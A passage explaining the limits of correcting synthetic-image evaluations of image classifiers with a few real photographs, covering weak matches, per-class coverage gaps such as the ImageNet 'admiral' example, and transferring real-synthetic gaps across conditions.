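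When the match is weak, the correction can make the estimate less precise. If the results in the example were unrelated and the tester still used $\lambda = 1$, the standard error would rise to 4.1 points, higher than with the photographs alone. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) describes the same risk when automatic labels are poor.

Correcting the overall accuracy does not correct the accuracy for each class. *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* shows how much classes can differ. It studies classifiers that give a short list of possible answers for each image. When the length of the lists was set using real images, they included the correct class about 94% of the time for every class reported. When it was set using only generated images, they included the correct class 99.9% of the time for barracouta and 0.1% of the time for admiral.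 The generator may have drawn naval officers for admiral, which is a butterfly in ImageNet. Two hundred photographs spread over 100 classes would provide only two per class, too few to find such errors.

The correction also requires photographs of the condition under test. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) proposes a way to avoid this, which is to estimate the gap between real and synthetic data from earlier tasks that have both. A tester could measure the gap for snow, rain and beaches, and apply the range of those gaps to benches in swimming pools. This works only if the new condition is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning nothing sets it apart from them in advance. This is doubtful for very unusual scenes, because the conditions with plenty of photographs are also the most common in generators' training data, and generators probably draw them best.
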